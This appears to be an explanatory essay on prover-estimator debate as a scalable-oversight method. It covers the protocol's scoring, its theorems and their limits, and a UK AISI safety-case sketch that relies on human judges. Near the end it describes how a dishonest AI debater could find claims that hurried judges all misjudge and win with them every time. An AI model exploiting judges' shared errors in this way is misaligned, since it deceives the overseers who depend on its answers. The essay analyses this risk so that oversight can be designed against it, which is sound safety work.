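Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller and smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true, so he doesn't have to find the error. A person judges the last claim.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
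2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob's probabilities for the first set of smaller claims together imply a new probability for the question. If this differs from his earlier figure, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
4. Alice chooses one of these claims, and the same scoring applies to it. For the last claim, the person's verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

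Suppose Alice supports a false answer with five claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which one. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick the false claim and would fail four times out of five. Now he can give each claim an 80% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. Suppose also that a person can judge each claim directly, and Alice picks one and says that 80% is too low. She gains 0.2 points if the claim is true, which happens four times out of five, and loses 0.8 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

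Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum average score against any Bob, however much computing power he has. They also prove that for any Alice there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and keeps her average score close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore scores best by answering correctly as often as she can.

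The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every smaller claim that comes up and that her argument is stable, meaning that slight errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the answer is wrong is at most 4%, however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion unreliable.

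If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a dishonest Alice still cannot benefit from an unstable argument, so the method becomes less useful but no less safe. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof. The revised paper appeared in July 2026.

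The theorem would also be difficult to apply in practice. The bound on Bob's computation is multiplied by 8 for each smaller claim in a round, or by about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which developers would not have, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns average scores over many debates, and the score in any one debate may favour the wrong side. A test with timed human judges would therefore need to compare the average scores of honest and dishonest provers. The percentage of correct verdicts, which most studies report, would not be enough. The time limit would affect only the small claim that a person judges at the end.

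### What a safety case asks of human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI system that a company trains through debate and then uses for its own AI research. The argument has four main steps:

- Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
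- Near optimal play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small during use, because training continues.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Human judgement enters at the second step. UK AISI requires a limit on judges' systematic error, which might come from shared biases or appeals to emotion. It tolerates random errors because it expects them to average out during training. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so the model must not add much systematic error.

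The sketch sets no limit on the judge's time. To gather evidence about human judges, UK AISI suggests trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where verdicts can be compared with known answers. It warns that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is tolerable. It also sees a gap in the existing experiments, because most used QuALITY and debates with few levels of argument. Elasky and colleagues also say their tests of AI judges address a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

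Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a safety case. Suppose 20 hurried people each judge the same 100 claims, and 10% of their verdicts are wrong. If the errors are scattered, with about two people wrong on each claim, a majority vote would correct almost all of them, and a debater would have nothing reliable to exploit. But if all 20 people are wrong about the same ten claims, voting would correct none of the errors, and a debater who discovered those claims could win with them every time.

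The published results of the timed studies give overall accuracy, which would be 90% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter would need many verdicts on each claim, from both hurried judges and judges with unlimited time. If haste only adds scattered errors, developers can compensate by adding judges. But if it leads people to believe the same false claims, developers need to give judges more time or keep such claims out of the debate.
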